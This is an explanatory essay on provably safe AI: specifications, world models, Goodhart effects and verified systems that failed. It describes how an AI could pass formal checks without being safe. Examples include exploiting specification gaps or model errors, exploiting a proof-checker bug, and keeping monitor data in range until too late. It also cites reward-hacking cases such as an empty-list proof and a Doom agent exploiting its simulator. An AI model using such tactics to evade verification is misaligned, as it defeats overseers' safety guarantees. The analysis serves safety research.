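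*Shell games* (tsvibt, 2022) compares some alignment proposals to perpetual-motion machines. Whenever a critic asks what lifts the weights on the wheel, the inventor points to a different part of the machine. tsvibt suggests asking where an AI system does its smarter-than-human work, when it gains new understanding, what determines the direction of its effects, and how much depends on human judgement. A plan without fixed answers may still be sound, just as different beams in a building may carry the load depending on where people put heavy objects. But tsvibt argues that showing each part is weak isn't enough to show that the whole system is safe.

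Dalrymple replied to the commenter that the world-modelling stage would mostly consolidate science people already understand. It might also have to repair a few gaps, where an AI could deduce from accepted theories that the real laws must be different. The ingenuity that produces large effects would go into engineering. That belongs to the planning stage, so the verifier can check the results of the most dangerous work.

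The answer works only if existing science is enough for the task. If making the strawberries required a new theory of how cells develop, an AI would probably have to supply it. That theory would become part of the world model, which the proof takes as given, so an error in the theory could undermine the guarantee.

Kolly and Segerie quote Soares as still sceptical that Dalrymple's "technical hopes will work out", though he thought it rare for anyone to have both such hopes and a plan that might be feasible if those hopes worked out.

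### What the proof removes and what it leaves

One reader of Dalrymple's 2023 list asked how a specification could prevent an AI from driving people insane with propaganda. Telling good arguments from manipulative ones seems to require a complete account of human values, or of how to do philosophy. Dalrymple replied that the only arguments the untrusted AI would submit are proofs that a policy meets the specification. Such proofs contain no claims about what people ought to want. People would settle those questions earlier, while writing the specification, with help from AI systems no smarter than themselves.

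This protects the overseers from the AI's rhetoric, but the overseers could still use the AI against the public. Dalrymple's world model is deliberately vague about human behaviour, but he acknowledged that someone could replace that part with a detailed model of how human nervous systems respond to language. The search might then produce a policy that manipulates people, and the proof that the policy meets the specification could still be valid.

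If the checker is sound and the AI has no way around it, nobody needs to:

- show that the situations after deployment will resemble those in training or testing
- know what the AI wants, or whether it is hiding its aims
- trust the AI that found the policy or the proof
- understand how the neural network works, or follow its plan
- find hidden triggers before deployment.

Safety then depends on the following:

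- **Specification:** It must rule out every harm that matters, including harms its authors did not think of.
- **World model:** It must include every effect of the approved output that bears on the specification, and at least one model in the set must be close enough to reality. It must also describe the sensors, because the proof can exclude only the forms of tampering that the model represents.
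- **Checker and equipment:** The checker must be sound, the hardware must run it correctly, and the policy in use must be the one that it approved.
- **Containment:** The AI must have no way to affect people or machines except through approved output.
- **Authors and auditors:** They must be competent and honest, as must anyone who can later change the specification, the world model or the permitted level of risk.

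## Can anyone write a specification that stays safe under strong optimization?

A proof can show that a system meets its specification, but not that the specification captures what people wanted. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular program-testing library, separates four levels: the properties people care about, the specification, the program that implements it, and the physical world. The specification gap lies between the first two.

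### A valid proof about a useless program

*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) contains a small real example. Vericoding means having an AI write a program together with a proof that the program meets a formal specification. One task was to sort a list of whole numbers and remove the duplicates. Given an input list *l*, the program had to return a list *r* that met two conditions:

- For every number *x*, *x* is in *r* if and only if *x* is in *l* and appears exactly once in *r*.
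- The numbers in *r* are in ascending order.

A language model wrote a program that returned an empty list, and the proof checker accepted it. The first condition requires the statements "*x* is in *r*" and "*x* is in *l* and appears exactly once in *r*" to be equivalent for every number *x*. If *r* is empty, *x* appears in it zero times, so both statements are false and the condition holds. The second condition requires *r* to be in order, which also holds because an empty list has nothing out of order.

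The first condition allows any selection of numbers from the input, as long as none appears twice. The mistake is easy to miss because the condition reads like a description of the right answer. A note in the task gives an example whose right answer contains six numbers. For that input, 2⁶ = 64 outputs meet the specification, but only one is correct. A better rule would require the output to contain every number in the input exactly once and no other numbers.

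An empty list is one of the easiest outputs to prove things about, so the model could find this answer without bad intentions. The specification had also appeared in an earlier benchmark, CLEVER, so at least two teams had the chance to notice the flaw.

### Goodhart's law

A measure that works well as a guide often stops working once someone tries to score highly on it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this applies to safety specifications. They write that a measurable proxy for harm may match people's judgements well in normal situations but stop matching them when an AI optimizes against it.

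A specification with a gap is more likely to fail as the optimizer gets stronger. Suppose one plan in a million is unsafe but still meets the specification, and that such plans finish the task faster than any others. A planner that considers ten plans has about one chance in 100,000 of finding one. A planner that considers a billion plans under the same specification will find about a thousand, and it will choose one of them because it is looking for the fastest plan.

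Let *G* be how good an outcome really is, *M* its score on the measure, and *ξ* the difference between them. Optimizing harder means accepting only outcomes with higher values of *M*. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) shows that the result depends on how often *ξ* takes extreme values compared with *G*. As extreme errors become more common, the link between score and goodness weakens until further optimization is useless. If they are more common still, further optimization makes outcomes worse, in some cases without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also defines a case in which the measure stays informative however hard the system optimizes. A flawed measure is therefore not always dangerous, but designers would have to know how it behaves in extreme cases, which are the ones they have seen least. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes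 this pattern in language models, where strong optimization leads to unusual outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data.

These results describe a system that maximizes the flawed measure itself. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes an imperfect reward will cause a catastrophe unless the description of that reward contains an astronomical amount of information. A safety specification usually works as a limit instead. The AI pursues some other objective, such as cheap electricity, and the specification rules out some of its plans. This is safer because an AI without hostile aims gains nothing by exploiting a gap in the specification that doesn't help with its task. But whenever the limit blocks an attractive plan, a strong planner will tend to find the most similar plan that the wording allows.

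Not every omission is dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the danger depends on the task, the environment and the actions available. If the robot arm's gripper cannot open, the arm cannot throw anything, so it doesn't matter that its specification ignores throwing. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* similarly proves that, under certain conditions, an agent with an imperfect reward can still do better than people do today if its designers constrain its capabilities enough. That is reassuring for narrow systems, but it doesn't help anyone who wants a specification to hold as capabilities grow.

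### Properties that people can specify

Some safety properties are easy to state exactly. Two drones avoid a collision if the distance between them stays above a minimum *d*:

|*p*₁(*t*) − *p*₂(*t*)| > *d* at every time *t*.

Memory safety is another example. The borrow checker in the programming language Rust guarantees that a program written in the language's safe subset will not make memory errors, such as reading memory it has already released. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* uses this example to show how little a specification need cover. The program won't make these errors, but it may do all sorts of other things.

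*AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists similar properties for AI agents. For example, an agent should operate only within approved systems, and a process should read or write only the resources it has permission to use. The paper argues that securing just the properties people can define formally would substantially reduce the ways an agent could exploit a system.

These properties concern positions, memory addresses and permissions, which engineers can measure or define exactly. A violation is also a specific event, which engineers can identify without waiting for its consequences.

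Outside computers, even a modest property can be hard to define. Ben Goldhaber and Steve Omohundro's project list *Provably Safe AI* (2024) suggests building a mechanical lock and proving that nobody can pick it. Readers asked what counts as picking. One asked about a robot arm that takes the master key from the owner's pocket, and another about an electronic key with adjustable cuts and pressure sensors. A reader with experience in cryptography added that cryptographers had taken decades to define concepts that seem much simpler.

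Omohundro replied that every security claim is relative to a class of attackers, and that for the most secure systems this class should include anything that obeys the laws of physics. He also proposed separating the part of the lock that senses the key from the part that checks it, so that an attacker could learn nothing about the right key. This is a good answer for a lock, because everyone agrees that the door should stay shut. Hatfield-Dodds still bet $10,000 against $1,000 that the project would fail or that nobody would attempt it. The person who took the bet later estimated the chance of success by the deadline at less than 10 percent, because no relevant project had started.

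### Attempts to define harm

"Harm" is far harder to specify because the word is vague and reasonable people disagree about borderline cases. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring a chatbot never to give advice that it *believes* is harmful, which would avoid having to predict every consequence. But a verifier would then need a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs, and nobody has one for an opaque neural network. The definition could instead be learned from human choices, but even unlimited data usually fit more than one account of what people want.

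The most developed approach uses causal models, which are sets of equations that show how each variable depends on others. Researchers can change one variable and calculate what would have happened instead. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition based on work by Beckers and others. It gives every outcome a utility, a score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and sets a default utility for what is normal in the situation. An event then causes harm if both of these conditions hold:

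1. The actual outcome has a lower utility than the default.
2. Some alternative event would have led to an outcome with a higher utility than the actual one.

Suppose an AI adviser recommends drug A, and the patient's outcome scores 0.5. Drug B would have led to 0.7. The recommendation caused harm if the default is 0.6 but not if it is 0.4, although the patient's experience is the same. The definition of harm lets whoever builds the model choose the default. Basing it on people's ordinary expectations would be risky with a capable AI, which could make its later actions count as harmless by first making life worse.

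The simple version also fails when two causes are each enough to produce the damage. Suppose two AI systems each open a valve, and either valve alone would flood a building. If the first system had kept its valve shut, the building would still have flooded, so by this test the first system caused no harm, and neither did the second. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the full definition of causation is more complicated than their sketch, and cases like this are one reason why. They call the definition "an appealing starting point" and say that applying it in a complex world model would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

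*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) divides definitions of harm into two groups. In causal accounts, a decision harms someone if it is a cause of harm to them. In counterfactual accounts, it harms them if they would have been better off without it. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) uses an example about tuberculosis treatment to show that the counterfactual approach can rank options in a circle. A simpler invented case has three equally large groups of patients and three treatments, with higher scores for better health:

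| Patients | Treatment A | Treatment B | Treatment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Group 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Group 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Choosing B over A leaves only group 3 worse off, while choosing A over B leaves groups 1 and 2 worse off. So B does less harm than A. By the same reasoning, C does less harm than B, and A does less harm than C. Repeatedly switching to the less harmful treatment in each pair would therefore never end.

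For narrow decisions the idea still works. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two actions, *a* and *a′*, where *a* gives better results on average. Among people in the same state *x*, the harm rate is the proportion for whom *a* turns out worse:

HR(*x*; *a*, *a′*) = *P*(*Y*(*a*) < *Y*(*a′*) | *X* = *x*),

where *Y* is the outcome. A specification could set a maximum for this rate, which would rule out a treatment that helps most patients by badly hurting a few. The outcome has to be a single number, however, and nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. The rate therefore depends on assumptions as well as data.

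Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail that starts from a harmful event described in ordinary language, rather than a mathematical definition, and considers several interpretations of it at once. This is a more honest way to handle vagueness than a falsely precise definition would be. But people would still have to trust a neural network to interpret "harm" correctly in situations unlike its training data.

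### Rules that are enough for safety

Dalrymple's answer, the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, is to specify only what is needed to prevent actively harmful outcomes, which *Safety First* describes as hopefully easier than achieving full alignment. Dalrymple compares this to an 80-decibel limit on music, which forbids many harmless sounds to be sure of excluding the damaging ones.

Such a rule can still permit other harms. A malicious neighbour could play music at 79 decibels all night, which would spare your hearing but keep you awake. The rule protects hearing because people know how sound damages it and can measure sound pressure. To prevent catastrophe, a list of such rules would have to cover every way an AI could cause one, including ways nobody has thought of. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the main difficulty with formal limits on AI agents is anticipating every class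 of unsafe action in open-ended environments.

Designers could make the rules so broad that no harmful route remains. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues mention requiring that an AI have no incentive to influence any part of the outside world. This might well be safe, but an AI that balances an electricity grid has to influence the grid. Each exception that lets the AI do useful work could also let it cause harm.

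A second idea is to use only bounded specifications, which an AI can satisfy completely. "Cause no collision this week" is bounded, whereas an AI told to "produce as many paperclips as possible" can always do better by optimizing harder. Dalrymple and colleagues require safety specifications to be bounded so that the pressure to optimize them stops once the AI has fully met them.

This removes one source of trouble, since an AI has no reason to take extreme measures to become safer than the specification requires. But the task itself may still be unbounded. If a specification allows a 0.1 percent chance of a serious accident each week, and taking more risk improves performance, a strong optimizer will use the whole allowance. Over a year, the chance of at least one accident would be about 5 percent. Designers would therefore need to bound the task as well as the safety rule, and Dalrymple's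 plan calls for bounded tasks.

### Boundaries as the thing to protect

Dalrymple has looked to the idea of boundaries for a short list of rules that covers many harms. People, and perhaps other living things and institutions, have an inside and an outside, and much of what we call harm involves crossing from one to the other without permission. *Boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality* describes his plan, in which people would keep the powerful AI contained and extract only plans for bounded tasks over limited periods, after verifying that those plans don't violate humans' natural boundaries, so the AI would never have to care about people for their own sake.

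One candidate definition uses a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates two parts of a system statistically. If *I* is the state inside a person, *E* the state of everything outside and *B* the state of the boundary, then *B* is a Markov blanket when

*P*(*I*, *E* | *B*) = *P*(*I* | *B*) × *P*(*E* | *B*).

In other words, anyone who knows the full state of the boundary learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside.

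Dalrymple admits that protecting boundaries has a major drawback. In remarks quoted in *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, he says such a system probably could not stop people dying of cancer, because cancer takes place inside the Markov blanket. It could still protect them from violence and pandemics. This may be acceptable as a temporary measure against catastrophe, but adopting it as a rule for all powerful AI would give up one of the main benefits people hope for.

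A commenter on the same post gave examples in which respecting boundaries differs from behaving well. For instance, a surgeon who cuts into a patient crosses a boundary but does good. The post's defender replied that there is no conflict if the patient has consented. This is sensible, but the specification would then need a formal definition of consent, and Dalrymple has said that he does not yet see how to work out the mathematics of rules for permitted crossings.

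In the commenter's other main example, which is more worrying, an AI runs the entire economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it themselves, and then stops maintaining the machines that keep them alive. It kills everyone without crossing a boundary. The defender suggested treating a broken promise as a kind of theft, which would make it a boundary violation. But this works only if the AI made a promise, and it stretches "boundary" to cover agreements as well as bodies. The longer definition would give a strong optimizer more room to find gaps.

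Researchers have also disagreed about whether Markov blankets can define a person's boundary. Suppose a world model divides a room into small regions, and a person might walk left or right. No fixed set of regions contains exactly the person in both cases. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* reports that Demski, an alignment researcher, once rejected Markov blankets and had no working alternative, though he saw no fundamental reason why one could not exist. Three other researchers disagreed with him, and he later changed his mind. A reply in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* accepts that nobody can pick out the blanket without knowing where the person is, but argues that the person's boundary is still basically a Markov blanket once their location is known.

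Even if a safety specification could locate people perfectly, it would still need to define which effects on them to forbid, because light, speech and medicine all cross a person's boundary. Demski said he would like a mathematical definition of "trying not to violate another agent's boundary", and the specification would need something close to that.

### Whole systems and short periods

Safety can be easier to define for a whole system than for its parts. Nobody can formally define what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image, but engineers can require a driverless car to keep a minimum distance from every person. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach, which they credit to their co-author Sanjit Seshia and his collaborators. Engineers then don't have to specify the vision system, although the proof still has to make assumptions about how often that system misses someone.

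Hatfield-Dodds agrees that safety is a property of whole systems, in which he includes the surrounding people and institutions, but he is more pessimistic. He declined to co-author the 2024 paper partly because he thinks both the specification and the world model are very hard to define. In a comment on *Provably Safe AI*, he challenges readers to write both for a biology laboratory, with rules that block unsafe outcomes but not the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who works on techniques for altering wild populations. Biology has no safety measure as simple as a minimum distance, which is enough for a car because most of the harm a car does comes from hitting things.

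Another way to reduce the demands on a specification is to rely on it only briefly. Kolly and Segerie report that Dalrymple is optimistic about finding rules that keep people safe for a few weeks, until something better is available. They warn that depending on a partial solution for decades could be risky. The 2024 paper also suggests deploying an AI for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

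Regular renewal lets people correct a rule that has started to fail. This partly answers *The Specification Trap* (2025), which argues that the weakness lies in fixing a specification permanently, because optimization then has an unchanging rule to get around. But people can only correct failures that they notice and survive, and slow harms are easy to miss. An AI that runs the economy could pass a check every week for years while people gradually lost the ability to do without it. To catch that, the specification would have to cover effects long after each week's plan had ended, so verification would lose much of the simplicity that a short period offers.

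### The dispute over DNA synthesisers

The argument about specifications has been sharpest over machines that manufacture DNA. Tegmark and Omohundro would demand safety proofs for DNA synthesisers and design software, with the high standard that designs be "provably safe for humans".

Hatfield-Dodds replies in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Biologists do not know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. He mentions recently discovered material in the gut that assembles itself into regular shapes, for reasons nobody understands. Predicting the effects of a new sequence would also take quantum chemistry far beyond anything possible today. A proof that a sequence is safe for humans would need all this knowledge, because "safe" covers every way the sequence could affect a body.

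Omohundro gives a general reply to such objections in a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, saying that people should design systems so that their safety *can* be formally verified. For DNA, this might mean a machine that makes only sequences from well-understood families. Such a machine could be useful for routine work, but it could not be used for much of the research that leads to new medicines.

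Dalrymple and colleagues describe an ambitious and a modest version of the proposal. In the ambitious version, an AI verifies that the risk of harmful uses of a sequence stays below a cautious limit, while accepting sequences that are good for human health. That requires a model of how molecular structure relates to disease, so Hatfield-Dodds's objection applies almost unchanged. The modest version is a synthesiser that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens".

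The modest version largely avoids the objection because nobody would have to predict what an unknown sequence does to a body. Experts would list the dangerous sequences and define how close a match must be, and the proof would show that the machine rejects every match. This would be valuable protection against a terrorist who orders a known virus, but much less so against an AI that understands biology better than the people who wrote the list, because it could design a pathogen that isn't on it.

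## Can a world model stay accurate when a capable AI acts on the world?

Even if experts could list every dangerous DNA sequence, a proof about a synthesiser would apply to the engineers' model of the machine, which might not match the real one. If someone swapped two of the real machine's chemical bottles, the world model would be wrong and the machine would make sequences that nobody had checked, even though the specification was right and the proof was valid.

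Dalrymple's scientific sufficiency hypothesis requires a model that is accurate enough and that experts can understand. Whether this is realistic depends on where the model's errors come from and which of them grow as the AI becomes more capable.

### Where the errors come from

Some errors in a world model come from gaps in science. Physics has few gaps that matter here. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the best current theories are completely accurate in certain domains, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those domains. Biology has far more gaps, so nobody can yet prove that an unfamiliar DNA sequence is safe for humans.

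A model with perfect laws can still start from the wrong facts. Whether a molecule poisons people depends on the state of their cells, which can't be worked out from the laws of physics alone. Dalrymple and colleagues would infer such facts from observations and allow cautiously for uncertainty. The robot arm has the same problem. If its sensor reads 90 centimetres when the gripper is at 91, the verifier will approve a move of 9, and the gripper could reach 100.9, inside the forbidden zone.

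The AI's actions can also make an accurate model outdated. Suppose engineers model an electricity grid from ten years of records, and an AI controller then makes power very cheap at 3 a.m. Factories move their work to the night, and demand no longer follows the pattern in the records.

Better science and sensors can reduce gaps and mismeasurements in a world model. But a more capable AI changes the world faster and in less familiar ways, for example by inventing devices that the model has no variables for. The errors caused by these changes tend to grow with capability.

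### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's reply

In a 2024 essay, Andrew Dickson argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world, so nobody should expect strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near term. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail. The tool did not cover the landing or a short circuit in the computer. By one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so perfect software would still leave about 80 percent of that risk.

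Living things are much harder to model than spacecraft. Dickson says predicting exactly how a new virus affects people would require simulating a whole human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Measuring the body's starting state would also be a huge task. Scientists at Google spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, and the data filled 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would need 1.4 million petabytes.

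Dickson doubts that AI will solve this in time. Human experts have already spent millions of hours on such models, so he does not expect AI at the level of a human expert to transform them. AI far above that level might, but by then the threats would already exist. He also asks how a buyer would know that a machine matches the one described in the proof and has no manufacturing defects or back doors. Guarantees would need continual physical inspection.

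Omohundro replied at length. On physics, he cites Sean Carroll's argument that known theory covers everything in ordinary experience. It holds for energies up to at least 10¹¹ electron volts, while chemical bonds involve fewer than 10. Omohundro also denies that a proof requires a simulation, and uses an ideal spring as an example. If a mass *m* on a spring of stiffness *k* moves at speed *v* at a distance *x* from its resting point, its total energy *E* never changes:

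*E* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*².

Since ½*mv*² cannot be negative, ½*kx*² can never exceed *E*, so the mass can never be further than √(2*E*/*k*) from its resting point. This limit holds for all time, whereas a simulation can only cover a finite period. A commenter doubted that anything as complex as a brain-like network could be simplified so neatly. Omohundro agreed that the network's behaviour would be hard to predict in detail, but thought people could still prove that it stays within limits.

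Omohundro also pointed to the world's five million bridges, many of which have lasted for centuries because engineers have reliable design rules. A critic answered that the rules work because engineers want their bridges to stand, and that someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could probably find a design that followed every rule and still fell. Omohundro accepted that current practice would not withstand powerful adversaries, which is why he wants stricter models.

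Choosing the right level of detail for such a model is difficult. In 2024 a container ship lost power and destroyed the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. Omohundro used this as an example of an accident that better-verified design might prevent, and a commenter asked how anyone would prove that a ship keeps its power. Such a proof is impossible at the level of basic physics but trivial at the level of a circuit diagram, because power sources in circuit diagrams never fail. Omohundro replied that engineers cannot rule out physical failures, but they can put a limit on their probability and contain the damage.

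Dickson goes too far when he says that no engineered system has a formal guarantee about its physical behaviour. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues verified part of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft that the US aviation regulator has since deployed. Their proof covers the physical motion of the aircraft, but it assumes that the aircraft respond correctly to the system's advice and have no mechanical faults.

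The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Omohundro proposes, for example, a tamper-resistant DNA synthesiser that makes a sequence only if a regulator has signed it cryptographically. He says he is not proposing to work out which sequences are safe, or to detect bad thoughts in a huge neural network. The world model for such a synthesiser has to describe a chip and a machine but not the human body, and biologists still have to decide which sequences to sign. Scientific sufficiency is plausible for machines that people designed. Dickson's objections remain strong for harms that reach people through their bodies, minds or economies, which include most of the catastrophes that the designs are meant to prevent.

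### Unknown flaws in other people's software

One reader of Dickson's essay imagined an AI writing a program that sends ordinary requests to other computers, one of which runs an old version of the MySQL database with a flaw that these requests happen to trigger. Programmers can prove that their own program behaves as intended, but the reader argued that to prove it harms nothing else, they would have to describe every way it could affect the rest of the world, including through flaws that nobody has discovered.

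The model could leave out the flaws and treat every unverified server as capable of anything after receiving a message, and the verifier could require safety in all those cases. But those cases would include disasters at whatever equipment the server controls, so the verifier would block almost every message.

If all infrastructure ran only proven code, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose, a world model could use a short description of what each system does. Omohundro expects the transition to be very hard and older systems to be open to attack until it is complete. Until then, the world model for an AI with general internet access will leave out the software flaws that a skilled hacker looks for.

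### Valid proofs with false assumptions

Verified software already in existence gives some evidence of how assumptions fail. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three programs that keep copies of data consistent across several computers. All three had machine-checked proofs. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs and found 16:

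| Location | Bugs | Example of a failed assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | The network delivers each message exactly once |
| Verification tools | 3 | The tools never approve an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | The written properties include every intended guarantee |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

One program used a network connection that can lose or repeat messages, although its proof assumed a reliable one. A repeated message could overwrite newer data with older data. Another program was written to receive each request from the operating system in one piece, and it crashed when only part of a request arrived.

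The table's count of zero protocol bugs is impressive, because even mature unverified systems have many. Verification worked for the parts it covered, and the failures occurred where those parts met everything else, typically in a few hundred lines of code. But the three programs were research prototypes, so the counts do not show how often commercial products fail.

Also in 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke the encryption that protects modern Wi-Fi networks, even though earlier researchers had proved its central step secure. When a phone joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a secret key. If the access point receives no reply to its third message, it sends that message again. The phone then reinstalls the same key and resets a counter whose values must never repeat under one key. An attacker who forces this reset can decrypt data the phone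 sends.

The proofs had shown that the key stays secret and that both devices are genuine, and both statements remained true during the attack. But the proofs did not cover how a device installs the key, and the standard's security depended on each key being installed only once. The weakness went unnoticed for more than a decade. Other researchers later reproduced the attack in a more detailed model and proved that some of the repairs prevent it.

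Processors can also undermine a proof about software. In 2018 researchers disclosed two such attacks, Spectre and Meltdown. Many processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next, running them early, and discarding the results if the guess was wrong. The discarded work still affects which data are in the processor's fast cache memory, and an attacker can infer secrets by timing later operations. A proof that programs cannot read each other's data may describe only the official results of instructions. The proof is still valid, but its assumption that discarded work leaves no trace is false. Omohundro himself cites Rowhammer, an attack that reads certain memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring cells flip. A purely digital model would not predict this because it treats those cells as independent.

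seL4 is among the most thoroughly verified programs in practical use. It is an operating-system kernel, the program that controls a computer's hardware and keeps applications apart. The seL4 Foundation reports a proof that, on 64-bit Arm processors, the kernel stops applications from learning information without authorisation. The proofs have assumptions, and Heiser (2026) lists among them that the code which starts the machine is correct, as is a small amount of code written directly in processor instructions.

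Release notes from seL4 (2026) describe two flaws that affected verified versions. One let a program with enough privileges crash the whole system during an operation on the processor's cache. The other could change a stored value when the kernel switched between programs. The proofs had assumed that both operations worked. Developers found several other faults in the same release while extending the proofs to new versions of the kernel, so verification also helps expose bad assumptions.

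### AI as a bug hunter

AI makes it much easier to search for gaps like these. Ten AI agents wrote a file-compression program called lean-zip and proved in Lean that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer describes using Claude to attack the program. They first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not see that the code was verified and give up.

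Claude's tools ran more than 105 million tests in about 19 hours and found no memory errors in the verified code, but they found a way to crash the unverified part that reads archive files. They also found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses.

The runtime error is an arithmetic overflow. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n* bytes. An attacker can label a 156-byte file as containing 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the largest number the processor can hold in one unit. Adding 24 exceeds that limit, so the total wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and tries to read in far more. The proofs about lean-zip assumed that the runtime was correct.

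Other verified software has had similar problems. The seL4 Foundation, in *The world's most highly assured and fastest operating system kernel*, thanks Anthropic for reporting several issues fixed in version 17.0.0, but doesn't say whether Claude found them. Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities that escaped verification in two cryptographic libraries. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these caused real decryption failures in part of the messaging app Signal. Some verified libraries have a better record. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* reports several bugs over nine years of use in HACL*, a library generated from 245,000 lines of verified code.

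A safety proof also depends on the proof checker being correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a Lean bug that made a bogus proof of the theorem appear correct. The bogus proof fit in a single screenshot, while Anthropic's genuine formal proof runs to 13 million lines. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and the developers have since fixed it. An AI that writes its own safety proofs would have many chances to exploit a bug like this. Engineers could reduce the risk by running each proof through several checkers written by different teams.

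In most of these cases, a researcher reported the false assumption and people had time to fix it. With a gatekeeper, the untrusted AI could be the first to find a false assumption.

### Why planners exploit a model's errors

Goodhart's law applies to world models as well as to specifications. A plan's predicted value is its real value plus the model's error, so a planner that chooses the plan with the highest predicted value favours plans whose value the model overestimates.

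Suppose every plan is worth 0, and the model's errors in estimating their value are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best of 10 plans will appear to be worth about 1.5, the best of 1,000 about 3.2, and the best of a million about 4.9. The model is equally accurate in all three cases, but the more plans are compared, the more it tends to overestimate the one that looks best. A safety check has a similar effect, because the only dangerous plans that pass are those whose danger the model underestimates.

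In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a neural network's imitation of the video game Doom, where it had to avoid fireballs for as long as possible. The agent learned to exploit errors in the simulation by moving in ways that stopped the monsters from firing. It survived for nearly 2,100 time steps in the simulation but only about 190 in the real game, no better than moving at random. When the researchers made the simulation less predictable, tricks that relied on its exact errors no longer worked, and the agent's score fell to about 900 in the simulation but rose to about 1,100 in the real game.

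Learned models have improved greatly since then. In 2025 Danijar Hafner and colleagues trained an agent called Dreamer 4 to find diamonds in Minecraft, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The agent practised only inside a model learned from recordings of people playing. It found diamonds in fewer than 1 percent of attempts, but no earlier agent had done so without practising in the real game. The training also discouraged the agent from straying far from what the human players did. This keeps an agent in situations where the model has plenty of data, but it also discourages the new kinds of plans that people would want from a very capable AI.

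Dalrymple's 2022 plan would train its policy inside the same world model that the verifier uses, so any error in the model that the training exploits would also affect the verification. Checking the policy against a separately built model would help, provided that the two models did not make the same mistakes.

### Allowing for error

Engineers can allow for model error by widening the deliberate overestimates that guaranteed safe AI already requires. If they raise the robot arm's margin from 10 to 20 percent, a hot motor that overshoots by 15 percent no longer carries the gripper into the forbidden zone. However, the wider margin also restricts the arm's movement. With the gripper at 90 centimetres, the largest move that the verifier approves falls from about 9.1 centimetres to about 8.3.

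A wider margin can compensate for a wrong number in the model, but not for an event the model leaves out, such as the arm throwing a wrench. Modellers can also bound the model's error numerically, but they have to justify that bound for situations nobody has observed.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both understandable and highly accurate, and note that such a model would itself be an AGI. They suggest using a nondeterministic model instead, which lists what a person might do without assigning probabilities. The verifier then has to show that the AI is safe in every case.

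Allowing for everything a person might do works well for physical safety. Suppose a pedestrian stands 6 metres from a driverless car's path and can move at up to 3 metres per second in any direction. The pedestrian could reach the path in 2 seconds, so by then the car must have either stopped short of that point or passed it. Nobody has to predict what the pedestrian wants. But if an AI gives advice, people could respond disastrously to almost any message, so a verifier that allowed for every possible response would approve almost nothing. To approve useful advice, the model would have to rule out some responses, which requires the knowledge of human psychology that the method was meant to avoid.

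Dalrymple's gatekeeper design also has a monitor and a backup controller to deal with errors that appear while the system runs. For example, if the arm starts at 50 and receives a request to move 20, the model predicts that it will stop between 68 and 72. If the sensor shows 73, the monitor detects the mismatch and can switch control to a backup that holds the arm still.

The monitor helps only if it detects an error before the error does damage. If the motor first overshoots by 15 percent on a move of 9 from position 90, the sensor will report the problem only once the gripper is already in the forbidden zone. A backup also needs a safe state that it can reach in time. Stopping works for a robot arm but not for an aircraft in flight, and shutting down an electricity grid may kill people. No backup controller can recall a new pathogen that an AI has already released. A capable AI with harmful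 aims might also keep the data within the expected range until it is too late to intervene.

### Does dangerous AI imply that accurate models are possible?

Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general answer to the objection that the world is too complex to model. Many scenarios in which people lose control of AI assume that it can reliably carry out complicated plans. An AI could do this only if it could predict the results of its actions, they reason, so any AI powerful enough to be a serious danger would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible.

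That may be true of the AI's own model, but people might not be able to use it, because its knowledge could be spread across billions of weights that nobody can interpret. Dalrymple's proposal would discard such knowledge, which might be what made a dangerous plan reliable.

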